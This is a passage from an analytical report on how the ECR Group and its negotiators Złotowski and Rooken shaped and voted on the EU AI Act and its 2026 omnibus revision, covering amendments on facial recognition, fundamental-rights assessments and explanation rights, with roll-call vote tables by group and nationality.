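Rooken's ban fits the second view, but it would stop police from using live facial recognition even to find an abducted child. Złotowski's text has a weakness too, since a station equipped to find people with dementia can also find suspects, and a later amendment of a few words would permit that use. His compromise still has a sensible basis, because searches for missing people usually benefit the person police are looking for, which makes them easier to justify than searches for suspects.

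### Rights for people affected by AI

Both men also proposed rights and safeguards that went beyond facial recognition. In amendment 2082, Rooken proposed that users of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. They would have had to check that the use was legal, identify groups at risk of discrimination and explain how they would reduce the harm. Amendment 2075 would have made them publish the assessment, and amendment 1906 would have put a similar duty on the companies that sell the systems.

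Złotowski's amendment 2081 describes a very similar assessment, and two of its items match Rooken's word for word, so they probably used a common source. But in Złotowski's version the user "may" carry out the assessment and "may" publish it. If a town bought software to help decide which welfare claims to refuse, Rooken's text would have required it to find out beforehand whom the software might treat unfairly, while Złotowski's would have let it skip this. The final Act requires the assessment from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from banks and insurers for certain uses, so the town must do it but an ordinary employer with hiring software need not.

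Złotowski was more demanding about explanations. Amendment 1149, which is also on Bielan's list, would have required that people receive an explanation with any decision that relied on a high-risk system and had legal or similarly serious effects. The explanation had to describe the system's role, the personal data behind the decision and the person's rights. Police and prosecutors could have withheld it only where necessary and proportionate for dealing with a specific offence. The final Act also includes a right to an explanation, but specifies its contents in less detail.

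Amendment 1147 went further by covering AI systems outside the high-risk category. For example, an online bookshop would have had to tell customers that it used AI to recommend books. Amendment 2254, on registering public authorities' use of AI, had no exception for the police, whereas the final Act does not make the entries for law enforcement, migration and border control public.

These substantial rights suggest that Złotowski wanted to do more than relieve companies of duties. Unfortunately, his exemption for recommendations would have undermined the right to an explanation, which applied only to high-risk systems. So a job applicant whom software had ranked last could not have demanded an explanation if a recruiter formally made the decision.

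Rooken's amendment 2605 would have given people the right not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by a high-risk system in Annex III. His amendment 2604 called for a right to complain, a right to collective action and a right to information, but it reads like an instruction to the law's drafters. It begins "Create a comprehensive remedies framework" and names no authority, procedure or deadline. The final Act lets people complain to the authorities that supervise AI products and lets consumer organisations bring collective actions.

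The two men also differed on emotion recognition. Rooken wanted to ban it. Złotowski's amendment 2069 would have let people give their view of the result and contest the decision, which implies that companies and authorities would go on using it.

### The group and the votes of June 2023

Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote* reported that the EPP had long opposed the ban on live identification. After an agreement between the groups not to table new amendments broke down, the EPP tried to restore exceptions for emergencies such as terrorism and child abduction. Petar Vitanov of the S&D accused the EPP of going back on what the committees had agreed. On 14 June 2023 the Parliament rejected the exceptions and kept the ban, according to The European Conservative. The digital rights organisation Access Now welcomed the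 result in *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), but objected that the text did not protect migrants at the borders in the same way.

HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists a vote on the committees' four amendments to Article 5(1)(d) and separate votes on other changes to Article 5, but does not break the results down by group. Only the name-by-name results can show whether ECR members, including the two negotiators, backed the EPP's exceptions. The large majority for the whole text does not show this, because an MEP could vote for the exceptions, lose, and still support the law. A vote for the exceptions would have contradicted everything Rooken had proposed, but Złotowski could have supported an exception for abducted children without changing his position.

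Some of the opposition to live facial recognition came from the right. Markus Buchheit of the far-right Alternative for Germany, which sat in a different group, compared the EPP's supporters of the technology to the Chinese Communist Party. The ECR Group published Rooken's call for a ban in its June statement without clearly adopting it as the group's position. The statement listed the group's demands that had made it into the text, which were research incentives, support for small firms, regulatory sandboxes and transparency, but a ban was not among them. Nothing in the negotiators' amendments supports the claim that the group wanted to let the police use the technology without limits.

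## How did the ECR Group vote on the AI Act, and on its revision in 2026?

Most of the ECR members who voted on the final AI Act in March 2024 supported it. Of the group's two negotiators, Złotowski voted for it and Rooken voted against it. When the Parliament adopted the AI omnibus in June 2026, most of the group abstained.

### Before the Act: the vote of May 2022

In May 2022, a month before Złotowski and Rooken tabled their amendments in IMCO and LIBE, the Parliament adopted a non-binding report on AI by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The report warned that the EU had fallen behind China and the United States and called on it to set global standards for the technology. Of the 54 ECR members who took part, 51 abstained and three voted in favour, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*.

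Poland's MEPs split evenly, with 22 in favour and 22 abstaining. The EPP and Renew had no abstentions, and the S&D and the Greens had only three between them, so nearly all the abstaining Poles must have been ECR members. Law and Justice, Złotowski's party, therefore seems to have abstained on a text that imposed no duties, though less than two years later almost its whole delegation voted for a law that imposed many.

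### The votes of 2023

IMCO and LIBE approved their version of the Act on 11 May 2023 by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists five ECR members. Złotowski, Rooken and Jadwiga Wiśniewska, another Law and Justice MEP, voted in favour. Eugen Jurzyca of Slovakia voted against, and Vincenzo Sofo of Italy abstained.

Rooken had an obvious reason to support this text, since it banned live facial recognition in public places. Złotowski's support is more surprising, because the text also put duties on the developers of foundation models, which he had tried to avoid. In the ECR Group's statement that day, he welcomed the sandboxes and the help for small firms. He also argued that Europeans could work a shorter week only if they became more productive, and that AI could help with that. He hoped the law would calm some of the "extreme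 views" of recent months, but said it would "need to be reviewed and updated as it develops".

Agence Europe reported that the full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Given these totals, the ECR Group could have either broadly supported the position or mostly abstained. The group welcomed the result without giving figures. Złotowski said that "technology will always move faster than we can control it" but that companies and public institutions still needed a framework of accountability. He called the text a good starting point for further amendments, especially where it affected innovation. This praise committed him to very little, because the trilogues were about to begin and he could still judge the final text separately.

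### The final vote in March 2024

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The two committees approved it on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The full Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

In the ECR Group, 38 members voted for the Act, 8 voted against, 13 abstained and 9 did not vote. Support was 64% among those who voted and 56% among all 68 members. The table compares this with the other groups, using totals from HowTheyVote.eu.

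| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Support among voters | Support among all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&D | 129 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 99% | 92% |
| EPP | 153 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 97% | 86% |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Renew | 80 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 90% | 78% |
| Identity and Democracy | 41 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 77% | 69% |
| ECR Group | 38 | 8 | 13 | 9 | 64% | 56% |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 | 14% | 11% |
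| MEPs outside any group | 20 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 56% | 41% |

Only The Left gave the Act less support than the ECR Group did. Even Identity and Democracy, which sat further to the right and included France's National Rally, supported it more. The ECR Group was also the most divided. In every other group, at least 72% of those voting made the same choice, including The Left, where most members voted against the Act.

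The division ran largely between countries. The names come from the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2024), sorted here by nationality.

| ECR members from | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Bulgaria | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Germany, Greece and Finland | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| Croatia, Slovakia and Romania | 0 | 1 each | 0 |
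| Spain | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Czechia | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Belgium | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Poles cast 22 of the group's 38 votes in favour. Of the other 36 ECR members who voted, 16 (44%) supported the Act. The ECR majority for the AI Act therefore came mainly from Law and Justice, with the Italians as its main ally. The ECR's Patryk Jaki, who abstained, was the only Polish MEP from any group who voted without supporting the Act.

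Dorien Rookmaker, a Dutch member recorded as voting in favour, later notified the Parliament that she had meant to vote against. Such corrections don't change the official result, but if her vote is counted as she intended, the Dutch members were four to one against the Act, and 63% of the group's members who voted supported it.

Whether a party was in national government explains part of the pattern. The Polish and Italian members, who cast 30 of the 38 votes in favour, mostly came from parties with ministers in the Council during the negotiations, while Vox and the Dutch opponents of the Act had none. The Czech Civic Democrats were an exception. Their leader was prime minister, and Czechia chaired the Council when it agreed its position on the Act in December 2022, but all four Czech members of the ECR Group abstained.

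### Why did the two negotiators part ways?

Rooken was one of four MEPs who supported the committees' text in May 2023 but voted against the final Act. The others were Abir Al-Sahlani, a Swedish member of Renew, and two Pirate Party MEPs, Patrick Breyer and Marcel Kolaja. Breyer was among the Parliament's strongest critics of facial recognition. All four Pirate MEPs voted against the Act.

Facial recognition is therefore the most likely reason for Rooken's change too. The trilogues had undone the ban on its live use, the part of the Parliament's text he had publicly defended.

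Rob Roos and Michiel Hoogeveen, the two other MEPs who had sat for JA21, also voted against the Act. Neither had negotiated it in LIBE, so they and Rooken may have shared a broader dislike of EU regulation. On the same day, Rooken and Roos also voted against the European Media Freedom Act, a law on the independence of the press. But both then supported a directive on settling consumer disputes out of court, so they were not rejecting every EU law. Facial recognition is still the better explanation for Rooken's vote, because a general dislike of regulation would have been just as good a reason to oppose the committees' text in 2023.

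Złotowski had reasons to vote either way, since the final Act went against his position on general-purpose models but included some of his other requests. The MEPs of his party, Law and Justice, voted with him almost unanimously. They may have followed his advice as shadow rapporteur, or he may have followed a position the party had already chosen.

The group as a whole had less guidance, because one of its shadow rapporteurs supported the Act and the other opposed it. This may help to explain why so many members abstained.

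### The AI omnibus: support in March 2026

The 2024 election had changed the ECR Group by the time the Parliament took up the AI omnibus. Rooken and Roos had left the Parliament. Vox had moved to a new group, Patriots for Europe, and three of the four Spaniards who had abstained on the AI Act appear under that group in the European Parliament's *Minutes of proceedings* (2026). The ECR Group now had about 80 members. Piotr Müller, a Pole from Law and Justice, negotiated for it in IMCO, and Assita Kanko, a Belgian who had abstained on the Act in 2024, led for it in LIBE.

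Besides delaying duties, the omnibus removes some overlap with the safety rules for machinery. It also bans the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, and it bans nudifiers, which are AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

IMCO and LIBE adopted their version on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The ECR members supported it. In the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, Müller called the vote "a step forward, but only a partial one". He wanted the Parliament to set realistic deadlines, leave more room for research and business use, and remove duties that companies could not carry out in practice.

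He also complained that the committees had rejected an ECR Group amendment asking the Commission to keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers. The amendment would not have lightened any company's duties. The Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models, so the records would have helped outsiders see whether large companies were influencing their supervisor, though how much would have depended on who could read them. It is hard to see a good objection to the idea in principle.

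On 26 March the full Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the news site PubAffairs Bruxelles. MEPs held 30 roll-call votes on the omnibus that day, 29 of them on separate amendments. In *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, a statement that appears to concern this session, the ECR Group said it had supported the compromise "with clear reservations". It accused the EPP and Renew of talking about competitiveness and then voting down proposals to help small firms and reduce paperwork.

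### Abstention in June

Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. The two committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). On 16 June the full Parliament adopted it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

Sixty-two of those abstentions came from the ECR Group. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that another 13 of its members voted in favour, none voted against and 6 did not vote, so 17% of those who took part supported the text. Only 23 MEPs in the whole Parliament had abstained in March, so at least 39 of the ECR members who abstained in June had not abstained on the earlier text.

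Müller had announced the abstention in the debate the day before. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Müller said the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. In a statement after the vote, the ECR Group said the deal risked giving the Commission more power, and Müller warned that Europe was becoming "a pioneer in regulation". Kanko was more positive. She thought the longer deadlines were better than nothing and called the ban on nudifiers "a small step for businesses and a giant step for women".

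The complaint about weak simplification doesn't fully explain the abstention. Renew also thought the deal did not go far enough, as Pisonero Hernández reports, yet 57 of its 68 voting members supported it. The ECR Group made much the same complaint in March but still voted in favour. One difference is that the March vote opened negotiations in which the text could still improve, while the June vote was the last one.

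The ECR Group tried to change the negotiated text. Müller, Cavedagna and Złotowski proposed one of the changes on the group's behalf in *Amendement 122*, which shows that Złotowski was still active on the file after Müller had replaced him as negotiator. MEPs never voted on the group's amendments because Parliament voted first on the negotiated text and accepted it by a large majority.

Złotowski's signature shows that he wanted to change the deal, but he could still have voted for it or abstained once the amendments failed. He more likely abstained, since nineteen Polish MEPs did, and Law and Justice had by far the largest Polish delegation among the groups that mostly abstained.

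The ECR's three Swedish members must have voted for the omnibus, because all 21 Swedish MEPs voted, none abstained, and no ECR member voted against it. One of the three, Charlie Weimers, had voted against the AI Act in 2024. The two votes are consistent, because someone who thinks a law is too burdensome can oppose it and later support modestly reducing the burden.

The abstentions did not affect the outcome, because the omnibus would still have passed by 423 votes to 119 if all 62 ECR members who abstained had voted against it. The group could therefore criticise the deal without endangering the delay it wanted. If the omnibus had failed, the duties for high-risk systems would have begun to apply on 2 August 2026. The Council adopted the omnibus on 29 June, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records.

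### A reversal, or the amendments of 2022 again?

The ECR Group's votes in 2024 and 2026 were on different questions, so they do not by themselves show that the group turned against regulation. In 2024 MEPs decided whether the EU should have an AI Act, and in 2026 they decided whether a particular set of changes made it light enough. A member could consistently think that the Act was better than no law and that the omnibus left too much of it in place.

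The group's demands in 2026 also resemble what Złotowski had proposed four years earlier. The June amendments that Agence Europe described covered research and the high-risk category, two subjects he had also addressed. Müller's complaint that the Commission was taking powers from the member states is similar to Złotowski's earlier attempt to stop it from writing its own technical specifications.

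The group's tone changed more than its demands. In 2023 Złotowski presented the Act as a way to make AI products safe and to reassure people who feared them. In 2026 Müller described the rules mainly as a burden on European companies. This may be partly because Złotowski was defending a text he had helped negotiate, while Müller was asking for changes to a law already in force.

In 2026, the group continued what Złotowski had begun on company duties. Its statements that year discuss fundamental rights and the victims of nudifiers, but none of them, including those by Müller and Kanko, calls for a ban on facial recognition in public places. The ban had been the main cause of Rooken, who had pressed hardest for it but was gone by then.
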